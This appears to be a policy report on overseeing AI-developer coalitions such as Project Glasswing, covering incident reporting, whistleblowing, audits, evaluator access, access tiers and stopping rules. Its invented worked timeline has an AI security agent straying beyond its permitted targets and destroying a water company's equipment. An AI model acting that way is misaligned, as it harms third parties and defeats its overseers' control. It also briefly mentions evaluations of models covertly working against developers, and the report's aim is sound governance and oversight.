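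Companies may hold back from reporting incidents because they fear the reports will be used as evidence against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In November 2026, Australia's government announced that it would make rapid incident notification compulsory, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website and the government judged the disclosure inadequate. It has also agreed to explore stronger assurances for companies through "limited use" protections, which would restrict how authorities could use a company's disclosures against it, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). These protections should encourage early reports, but if they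 are too broad, a company could avoid penalties just by reporting its own wrongdoing first.

These rules mostly don't cover near misses and test accidents, even though they can reveal how partners misunderstand one another. In 2026, Anthropic was testing models with a partner called Irregular. A "misunderstanding" between the two left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. In a follow-up, lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not given them the information they requested, and asked for a complete timeline and the full findings of an outside review by the evaluator METR (Office of Rep. Casar). An overseer would do well to send the same questions to both companies separately, since each would have to explain what it thought the other had done.

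### Whistleblowers who work for a partner

SB 53 protects whistleblowers mainly at the company that trained the model. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Employers may not retaliate against any employee under California law who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. Only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that may not break any law.

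A security engineer at a partner company could try to claim the wider protection. The statute defines a covered employee by job and doesn't expressly require the frontier developer to be the employer. But it requires the developer to notify all covered employees of their rights, by posting notices in its own workplaces or writing to them every year, which suggests the legislature had the developer's own staff in mind. The engineer would be safer relying on the general rule for reports of lawbreaking, which protects against retaliation by the engineer's own employer.

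California's whistleblower protections generally don't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. New York's existing whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even when the danger may not be illegal.

None of this protects the partner as a company. If the engineer reports a danger, the developer could respond by ending the partner's access to the model. The engineer may keep the job and the developer may not have broken any whistleblower law, but other partners will see what happened and may be less willing to report problems themselves. California's fine for retaliating against an employee is also at most $10,000 per violation, though the employee can sue for damages too. An overseer who wants partners to report problems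 has to look for protection in the coalition's contracts.

### A worked timeline

In an invented incident in the EU, a security firm in a coalition, the operator, runs an AI agent to look for flaws in its own network. Another member, the builder, developed the agent and the general-purpose model behind it. The builder is a large California company that has signed the EU code. A third member, the host, runs the agent on its cloud servers. On day 0 the agent strays outside its permitted targets and wrecks specialised control equipment at a water company unconnected to the coalition. Nobody is hurt, but the equipment will take months to replace.

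| Day | Water company | Operator | Builder | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that its equipment has failed | Has logs showing that the agent strayed, but nobody has read them | May have an automatic alert that nobody has reviewed | Has traffic records but no reason to search them |
| 1 | Traces the traffic to the host and complains | Hears from the host, checks its logs and recognises its agent | Knows nothing more | Can identify the operator's account |
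| 2 | May still not know who ran the agent | Tells the builder | Learns that its model was involved | Still has the traffic records, unless it deletes them automatically |
| 15 | Knows whatever the members or authorities have told it | Has explained how it was using the agent | Has reported and is investigating | Has supplied records, if somebody asked |

On day 0 no member has to report anything under the AI rules, because none of them knows what happened. The water company may have to report the disruption under critical infrastructure laws. On day 1 the operator knows enough to report the incident, but neither it nor the host has a duty to do so under SB 53 or the EU code, because neither developed the model. Whether the builder hears about the incident depends on the members' contracts.

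The builder learns of the incident on day 2. The code's shortest deadline, two days, applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the builder's first report is due on day 4. If the operator had taken legal advice until day 10 before telling the builder, the report would have been due on day 12, and nobody would have missed a deadline. Such a delay would be much harder inside one company, where the people who ran the agent and those who built it would share an employer.

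By day 15 the builder may still have nothing to report in California, because the agent injured nobody and the damage is far below $1 billion. If loss of control of the model had injured a worker at the water company, the builder would have had to report it by day 17, 15 days after discovery. The deadline would have been 24 hours if there was still an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The answer would change if the agent were a high-risk system and Article 73 fully applied. Under the draft guidance, the operator would have to alert the builder and the authorities by day 2, whether or not its contract required it. The builder's deadline is less clear, because Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the count starts when the operator becomes aware on day 1, the builder's two-day report is due on day 3. But Freshfields describes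 the ordinary 15-day limit in the draft guidance as running from the provider's own awareness, which by analogy would give the builder until day 4. Members would be wise to count from the first day any of them knew.

Evidence of an incident could disappear before anyone reports it. The builder will want to change the agent to prevent a repeat, and the host's systems may delete traffic records on schedule. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A coalition outside Article 73 needs a similar rule in its contracts. The rule should allow the agent to be switched off at once and require that a copy of it be kept, along with everyone's logs.

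### Contract terms that prevent silence

A coalition can close most of these gaps when it writes its founding agreement. The agreement should name one organisation as the reporter, normally the builder, which is likely to have the legal duty already. Any member that suspects a serious incident should have to tell the reporter within 24 hours, without waiting to establish the cause. The reporter then has another 24 hours to notify the authority and send the members involved a copy of the authority's receipt. A member that hasn't seen the receipt by then must report what it knows directly to the authority.

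In the water company example, the operator suspects its agent on day 1, so the builder hears by day 2 and the members see a receipt by day 3. If they see no receipt, the operator and the host each report on day 3. The receipt is important because a promise that "somebody will report" doesn't show anyone whether a report was made, especially where official reports are confidential. A shorter legal deadline would still override these periods, and naming a reporter wouldn't release any other member from its own legal duties.

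Backup reports will produce some duplicates and false alarms. That seems acceptable for serious incidents, but applying the same rule to every minor fault would give the overseer more reports than it could handle. A stronger objection is that members will tell one another less if everything they say may reach a regulator. Glasswing's partners asked for confidentiality largely for this reason. The agreement can partly address this concern by keeping technical details from the public until the affected company has fixed the flaw, while letting the authorities have them immediately.

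The agreement should also say that no confidentiality term limits what a member, its employees or its contractors may tell a regulator, law enforcement agency, court or legislature. This should cover faults in the AI system, accidents in its use, and flaws the system finds in other software. Members shouldn't need the developer's permission or have to warn it first. SB 53 already bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from going to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but a partner company has a similar right only if the coalition's agreement grants it.

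That right is worth little if the developer can cut off a member for using it. The agreement could forbid the developer to suspend or downgrade a member for making a good-faith report. It could also require the developer to give written reasons, copied to the overseer, if it suspends a member within six months of that member's report. The developer could still act at once against a member that was misusing the model, but it would have to show the overseer its evidence.

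## Checking the coalition's claims from outside

After receiving reports, an overseer still has to check whether they are true and complete. That usually takes an auditor, who needs records from several independent organisations when auditing a coalition.

An auditor's right to see records normally comes from a contract. An auditor hired by the developer can read the developer's logs, but can't inspect a partner's offices to check which flaws the partner fixed. The members therefore have to grant access in their founding agreement, before any of them has something to hide. Their internal auditors may not be much help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, and seven got 0 per cent for internal audit. The scores are for written commitments, so some firms may do more in practice.

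The auditor then has to match the members' records. A cloud host may log a session by account number, the developer by an internal code, and the partner by the name of the employee who ran it. Even the dates can differ. When Anthropic switched its public dashboard of Glasswing findings from Pacific Time to UTC, some dates moved a day later, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). Using a shared session number in all the members' logs would remove much of this work.

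Matching also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody recorded. Suppose the developer logged 40 incidents and the partners logged 25, with 10 on both lists. Together they logged 55 different incidents. The developer caught 10 of the partners' 25, or 40 per cent. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and 45 are on neither list. This assumes that the two sides notice incidents independently, but in practice both will notice the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

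The members need to agree on how to count events. If five members find the same flaw in shared software and each repairs two products, they can truthfully report five findings, one flaw or ten fixes. An auditor should settle which of these to count before collecting any figures.

### Glasswing's public ledger

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether outsiders can check such figures. They had almost no data at first, so in April 2026 the security firm VulnCheck searched the public database of software flaws for Anthropic's name and found 40 records that credited its researchers or their affiliates. In May Anthropic began publishing a ledger of the flaws its models had found in open-source software.

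Each entry in the ledger starts as a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. Anthropic publishes the details when the period for fixing the flaw ends, and anyone can then check that they produce the same fingerprint. This makes it hard to change a finding after its fingerprint is posted. It can't show that the flaw is real or that the ledger is complete, and the date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records. An outsider who saves a copy of the ledger at every update can at least prove that an entry was there by a certain date.

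Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, analysed the ledger in November, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported the results. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2, of which 7,349, or 19.4 per cent, were in the ledger. They break down as follows:

| Ledger entries | Number | Share of all entries | Share without duplicates and withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1,654 | 22.5% | |
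| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% | |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% | 92.2% |
| Awaiting disclosure | 193 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Total | 7,349 | 100% | 5,276 entries |

Some of the figures in the press account are wrong. The magazine says the 4,866 reported flaws are almost 13 per cent of the 5,276, but that is their share of all 37,966 candidates. It says the 217 fixes are less than 0.5 per cent of the candidates, but the correct figure is 0.57 per cent. It also reports 1,668 duplicates among the entries added since September, which is more than the ledger's total.

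Calling the 5,276 remaining entries validated is a more important mistake. According to Anthropic (2026), 3,225 of the 5,087 findings it had reported went straight to maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, without the usual check by an outside security firm. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

Anthropic's dashboard and ledger give different counts of fixed flaws. On the same day in November, the dashboard counted 629 and the ledger 217. Earlier counts also differed. In June VulnCheck compared 27 fixes with an announced 88 security advisories, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Between that analysis and November, the dashboard gained 208 patches and the ledger only 15. Garrity's conclusion that fixes have stalled therefore depends on the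 ledger's figures and conflicts with the dashboard's.

A likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic identifies a flaw in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends, so a patched flaw can still be listed as merely reported. If so, about 400 of the 4,866 already have patches. Garrity suspected instead that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and reviewed it too little. An auditor could settle this in a day or two by asking for the list of 629 and checking each against the project's public code.

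Even 629 is only 12.4 per cent of the findings reported. Anthropic says this is because people, not models, are the bottleneck. In October, according to figures relayed by Infosecurity Magazine, it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, and had launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. The count of direct reports then fell to 3,225, mainly because Anthropic found many duplicates among its own findings and stopped counting them. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the total, but the correction also shows how hard it is to keep a consistent count even inside one company. Fifty organisations scanning the same software would probably produce many more duplicates.

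### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic reports that outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, a true-positive rate of 94.2 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, saw a much lower rate. He received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by November 6. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed but of low severity. Even if the other nine were all genuine, the rate would be only 44 per cent. An earlier batch of five had contained one real vulnerability.

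Both sets of figures could be accurate. Anthropic counts a bug as a true positive even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, such as when an attacker couldn't normally reach that part of the code. The 94.2 per cent also covers only the 17 per cent of candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and Anthropic puts the most serious ones first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. cURL is also only one project, and its maintainer may be stricter than most.

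The severity ratings are also in doubt. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 per cent critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity concluded overall that Glasswing was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings". The evidence that it is overwhelming them is fairly good, since Anthropic has passed much of the checking on to volunteers, although some of them asked it to. It is harder to judge whether the findings are underwhelming, because patches take a long time and the ledger leaves out most of what the partners did.

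The ledger covers only open-source projects, so partners' fixes to their closed commercial software don't appear in it. Published entries do include flaws in partners' open-source products, such as Cisco's antivirus program ClamAV and Firecracker, which Amazon developed to run cloud software. Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws, by contrast, already outnumber all the fixes in the ledger. In its May update, Anthropic gave examples for the partners' closed software, saying that Palo Alto Networks had shipped more than five times its usual number of patches and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. An outsider can count the patches but can't tell how many of the flaws the model found.

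The same problem affects Glasswing's best-known figure, the ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic and its partners had found by May. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own open-source scans had by then produced 6,202 findings rated high or critical, most of which had not been reviewed. An auditor should ask whether the ten thousand includes those findings. If it does, the partners may have found fewer than 4,000 of the total.

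### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems or records. They can check much that a public ledger leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI both started embedded evaluator programmes in autumn 2026, after pledging independent assessment in a White House accord on superintelligence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio,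 a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their narrower tasks. Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

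The terms differ a good deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms at length, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of an employee | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models, selected tests and their records, for six weeks |
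| Main limits | No customer data, privileged material or, normally, model architecture | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to | OpenAI approves the team and any further access |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may criticise its redactions | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |

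METR's rights at Anthropic are the strongest. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard failed, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what it was. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down. It also acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

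Critics doubt that any of this is independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI has a reasonable security interest in vetting people who will see unreleased models, but that doesn't justify choosing whom the assessors interview. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, but it set a useful standard that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it for money or operations. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Goodfire looks more like a contractor. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had considered buying the company, according to The Information as cited by thezvi.

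For a coalition, the exclusion of customer data may matter more than any of the rules on publication. The prompts and outputs of Glasswing's partners are presumably customer data, so METR's team could examine Anthropic's monitoring rules without seeing the sessions those rules are meant to catch. The team also has no right to visit a partner and check whether a flaw was fixed. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, so they reveal even less about customers. Embedded evaluators can therefore test a developer's claims about its model and safeguards much better than they can test the partners' claims about what they did with the model.

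The partners could close part of this gap by agreeing, as a condition of membership, to let an evaluator see their sessions. One evaluator has already worked across several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, asked each what it could disclose, and wrote a single public report. A coalition could use the same procedure, though its members' right to withhold information would need to be much narrower.

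### Pooled audits

Banks face a similar problem with cloud companies, because hundreds of them may depend on the same supplier and none can easily inspect it alone. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for a technology service that supports a critical or important function must let the bank, its auditor and its supervisor inspect the supplier. The detailed rules allow banks to use this right together, in a pooled audit. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks and insurers, has organised such audits of large cloud companies. In outline, a pooled audit works like this:

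1. Banks that use the same supplier agree which services and controls to examine.
2. They lend auditors to a joint team or appoint an outside firm.
3. The team inspects the supplier's sites and records and tests its controls once for everyone.
4. Each bank receives the results, decides what they mean for its own business and presses the supplier to fix what matters to it.

A joint audit can save a lot of work. If twenty banks each spent 100 working days on an audit, they would use 2,000 days. A joint audit of 300 days, plus 20 days of follow-up at each bank, would take 700. The supplier would host one inspection instead of twenty, and a small bank would gain expertise and bargaining power it couldn't get alone.

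Each bank remains fully responsible for its own compliance, so it can't rely on the joint report alone. It has to check that the audit covered the services and locations it actually uses. It must also examine its own controls, such as who has access, who holds the encryption keys and whether anyone reads the alerts. Even a secure cloud service won't protect a bank that has given a former employee an administrator's password. The rules also forbid banks from relying indefinitely on certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides.

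Members of an AI coalition could use pooled audits in almost the same way to inspect the developer or a shared host. An EU bank that used Anthropic's model for a critical function would probably already have inspection rights. But in a pooled audit the customers inspect the supplier, and a coalition's overseer also needs someone to inspect the customers. Because the members all rely on one joint team, they would all miss any fault it overlooked. And since they choose that team, an outsider should be able to see the team's working papers and repeat some of its tests.

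### An audit plan

An audit should start from one claim that could be shown to be false, such as "members fixed 500 serious flaws between January and June". The auditor should define "flaw", "fix" and "serious" in writing, then use the decision map to list everyone who holds relevant records, including cloud hosts. For each fix, the auditor needs the model's original finding, the partner's confirmation and the repaired code. If the code is secret, the auditor can inspect it on the partner's premises.

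Visiting only a few members is risky. If one of fifty members keeps false records, visits to ten chosen at random have a 20 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should instead check a small random sample of records from every member, then visit about ten members, some picked at random and some because they use the system most or report suspiciously little. If a tenth of a member's records are wrong, a random sample of 29 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one bad record. For fifty members, that means checking 1,450 records, which is a lot of work but feasible for a team. The sample should come from the developer's or host's logs as well as the members' own lists, since a member can leave an embarrassing event off its list.

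Conflict checks have to cover every member of the coalition, not only the one that pays the auditor. A consultancy such as Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, probably has clients among any fifty large companies. The auditor should disclose any shares, fees, job offers and recent work involving each member, and let a different firm audit any member with which it has a conflict. The members should pay into a common fund in advance, so that none can stop the audit by withholding payment.

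No member should be able to veto publication of the audit report. If fifty members each had to approve it, and each independently had a 98 per cent chance of doing so, the report would have only a 36 per cent chance of being published. Each member could have two weeks to request redactions of its own information, within categories fixed before the audit begins, such as unpatched flaws and personal data. The auditor would publish the number of redactions each member obtained and whether they affected the conclusions, and would send the overseer the full text.

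## Setting the rules for membership, access and stopping

A coalition with a powerful model has to decide who else may use it, what recourse a rejected applicant has, and who can switch the model off. An overseer can inspect these decisions if the coalition has written down how it makes them.

Firms admitted to Project Glasswing seem to have benefited substantially. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms had already barred from its models. Relative to the barred firms, those with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4 per cent. Anthropic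 didn't choose the partners at random, and Chinese firms publish flaws under different rules, so access may not explain the whole difference.

Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and sell what they find, got no access to the model. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in non-partners' code. The companies left out of Glasswing therefore got some extra help from human researchers, but not the model.

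### Who should choose the defenders

Some critics accept that Anthropic had to restrict the model but deny that a private firm has the standing to decide who gets protection first. *The Mythos Paradox* calls Glasswing the most responsible option available but objects that one company set the order of access to such a powerful capability. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* objects instead that the programme was voluntary and improvised, so nothing obliges the next developer to be as careful. A law could address both objections, whereas a better choice of partners would not address either.

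The objection about standing is strongest for political choices. Somebody has to decide which governments may prepare before a model spreads, and whether a firm with foreign owners counts as a defender. Voters can eventually remove a minister who makes these decisions badly, but people whose hospital or power company Anthropic left out have no such remedy.

Anthropic argues that a restricted release would give the most important defenders a head start. It said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and in June it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Crespo, in *Claude Mythos*, supports this approach and compares it with aviation and nuclear power, where operators must show that a system is safe before they use it widely. The comparison also supports the critics, because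 a public authority, not the manufacturer alone, decides whether a new type of airliner may carry passengers.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the user list failed to keep out members of a private online forum, who got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The founder of the security company AISLE also showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough, though detecting a known bug is easier than finding a new one. But *The Mythos Paradox* points out that admitting more members also creates security risks, since each one is another target for foreign spies, and probably an easier one than Anthropic.

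By June Anthropic had a stated criterion. It said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. This is better than no criterion, but Anthropic made the estimates itself and didn't publish them. Most countries have fewer than 100 million inhabitants, so a strict version of the test would exclude their national power grids. The test also measures only how much damage an attack could do, not whether the organisation could have defended itself without the model.

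An overseer should also look at how organisations got Anthropic's attention. Axios reports that they spent two months privately lobbying for access, which probably favours large companies with good contacts. It adds that selective access lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. An overseer could test for favouritism by comparing the admitted organisations, Anthropic's existing customers and a sample of the organisations it refused.

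Giving the government a say doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In late April, according to The Next Web, an official said the White House opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. Its reasons were the risk of misuse and the concern that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the model for federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. The government was therefore judging other applicants while competing with them for capacity. Its opposition evidently didn't last, since the June expansion was even larger.

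### OpenAI's preference for rules

OpenAI presented its own programme as an alternative to choosing partners by hand. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and access for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

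OpenAI's practice is closer to Anthropic's than this suggests. In the same announcement, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers at first. An earlier version of OpenAI's programme had an "invite-only" scheme for the most permissive models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes the same pattern with a later model, which went to selected customers before the rest of the approved group. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which identity checks can't measure.

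Both companies apply rules to most applicants but handpick the few who get the most dangerous tools. Rules are easier to oversee than selection, because an overseer can compare two similar applications and ask why only one succeeded. Rules favour applicants with the right paperwork, but a small firm can at least find out which paperwork it needs.

### What became of the independent body

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, whose author helped design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes turning Glasswing into an industry body with its own board, funding and decision-making. Other developers might join such a body but would be reluctant to submit to one led by a competitor. Members would publicly promise to follow its code, and the US Federal Trade Commission could then treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which works this way, has issued more than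 120 compliance actions.

Separate funding would make it harder for Anthropic to threaten the body, but if all the large developers paid for it, they might still protect one another from newcomers. The proposal warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel whose competitors have to beg for licences. Excluding a rival may also break competition law.

At the launch, Anthropic had itself tentatively suggested an independent body, but it didn't say the body would decide who got access.

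Anthropic hasn't announced such a body. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced Glasswing and the older verification scheme with three tiers of access on October 6. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched a "Cyber Mission" under its own name, with models and on-site engineers for critical infrastructure and free scans for open-source projects. The published tiers addressed part of the complaint about hand-picking, but Anthropic decides who is admitted, along with the US government for the highest tier.

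An applicant's access tier greatly affects what it can do with a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 5.5 model ten multistage attack exercises, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts. Four attempts succeeded with the lowest tier, and 34 with the middle tier. A testing firm that Anthropic wrongly places in the lowest tier instead of the middle one therefore loses most of the capability it applied for.

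A rejected applicant has no independent appeal. Anthropic's published rules let it reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps an applicant that forgot a certificate, but it is much less useful to one that thinks Anthropic misread its own rules, because Anthropic also decides the second application. OpenAI's published guidance doesn't describe an appeal either.

Help Net Security reports that, under the new rules, Glasswing's existing members needed no new approval for the models they already used, but that a newcomer to their tier has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it can't do in the tier below. An overseer should ask Anthropic for a date by which existing members must meet the same standard.

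### A stopping rule for twelve members

Suppose that a coalition of twelve votes on whether to stop its system whenever somebody raises an alarm. If the danger is real, each member votes to stop with probability 0.6. If it isn't, each still does so with probability 0.1. The members decide independently, and k votes are enough to stop the system. The probability of a stop is then the sum of the probabilities of getting k votes, k + 1 votes and so on up to twelve:

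P(stop) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from k to 12

Here p is 0.6 or 0.1, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of twelve. With a low threshold, it is quicker to work out the chance of too few votes and subtract it from 1. For a real danger and a three-vote rule, that gives:

1 − (0.4^12 + 12 × 0.6 × 0.4^11 + 66 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^10) = 1 − 0.0028 = 99.7%

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of a false stop |
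|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 11% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 67% | 0.005% |
| 12 | 0.2% | Practically none |

If a coalition requires a simple majority to stop a system, it misses a third of real dangers. Requiring unanimity is far worse, because any one member can keep a dangerous system running.

Letting a single member block a launch can be the right rule. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, where every station reports in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket. A delay usually does much less harm than an explosion. But if hospitals or banks already depend on an AI system, stopping it for 72 per cent of false alarms would do a lot of damage, and members would soon drop the rule. One compromise is to let any member pause a new feature or upgrade, but require three or four votes to stop a service already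 in use.

The choice between three and four votes depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a false stop. If 50 of every 1,000 alarms are real, a three-vote rule catches nearly all 50 but also causes about 105 false stops. A four-vote rule causes only about 24 false stops but misses 0.6 more real dangers on average. Three votes are better only if missing a real danger does more harm than about 130 false stops. That could easily be true of a model that can break into power stations, but probably not of one that sorts invoices.

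A fixed vote threshold also fails as the coalition grows. With fifty members, a three-vote rule would stop the system in 89 per cent of false alarms. A ten-vote rule would stop it in about 2.5 per cent of them, and would still stop it in practically every case of real danger. More members can therefore make a stopping rule more accurate, if they judge independently.

### When members share an interest

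Members often won't judge independently. They may all be about to launch products that use the model, or own shares in its developer, or rely on the same monitoring tool. Suppose that in one of every three real dangers, stopping would be so damaging to every member that nobody votes for it, and that in the other two each member votes to stop with probability 0.9. Each member's overall probability of voting to stop is still 0.6. But the one-vote, three-vote and seven-vote rules now all catch only 67 per cent of real dangers, because lowering the threshold doesn't help when nobody votes to stop.

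Members can also panic together. Suppose one false alarm in nine makes each member vote to stop with probability 0.9, and the other eight persuade nobody. Each member's average probability of voting to stop on a false alarm is still 0.1, but the share of false alarms that cause a stop under the seven-vote rule rises from 0.005 per cent to 11 per cent.

An outside voter can help when all twelve members stay silent, but only if the vote carries enough weight. Under a three-vote rule, one outsider added as a thirteenth voter couldn't stop the system in those cases. If the outsider can stop the system alone, judges danger as well as a member does and doesn't share the members' commercial interest, the coalition catches 87 per cent of real dangers instead of 67, but false stops rise from 11 to 20 per cent. Even an outsider who recognises only 40 per cent of real dangers would raise the share caught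 to 80 per cent. The members shouldn't be able to dismiss the outsider or cut the outsider's pay after an unwelcome vote.

Requiring published reasons works differently, by making it harder for members to stay silent about why they voted as they did. A member that votes to continue for commercial reasons has to give a better reason in public or reveal the real one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose naming whoever overrides a warning while keeping the names of those who raised it with the supervisor. Those names are harder to protect in a small coalition. If twelve members vote and the record names nine who wanted to continue, everyone, including the developer they depend on, can work out who the other three are. It would be safer to publish the vote count and the reasons without attribution, and give the overseer the full list.

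A regulator that can stop a deployment without any member's vote can act even when all the members have the same reason to stay silent. This power may also change votes even if it is never used, since members that expect a government shutdown have a reason to make a smaller stop themselves. But the regulator still needs information from the members, and it may have interests of its own, as the White House did over computing capacity. It should also have to publish its reasons, which the US government didn't do when it forced the June suspension.

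Some stops shouldn't require a vote. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a preset level, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. Anthropic's access rules do something similar on a small scale. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A coalition could also suspend an AI agent automatically whenever it goes beyond its permitted targets or its logs stop recording.

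A stop also doesn't have to apply to every user. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends schemes that keep access open for allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when a government restricts it for others. The coalition should list these users in advance. Their exemption should lapse if the danger comes from the model itself, because a faulty model is unsafe even when trusted users run it.

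### The minimum written rules

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a useful standard for any answer about who can stop a system. It should give a named decision-maker, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. They would rather read an admission that nobody has stopped anything yet than a description of a process. The number they find most informative is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. An overseer can apply the same standard to admission and expulsion, and should ask for written rules that cover at least the following:

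- Joining. The rules state the criteria, the evidence applicants must provide, who decides and by when. A member that competes with the applicant takes no part in the decision.
- Refusal and appeal. A rejected applicant gets written reasons and can appeal to people who didn't make the decision, most of them from outside the coalition. A deadline of 30 days would be reasonable for most cases.
- Existing members. They meet any new criteria by a fixed date.
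- Stopping. The rules name who can stop what, how many votes it takes, how the threshold changes as membership grows, and which events stop the system automatically.
- Restarting. The rules say what evidence the coalition needs and who judges it, so that the developer can't simply switch the system back on the next morning.
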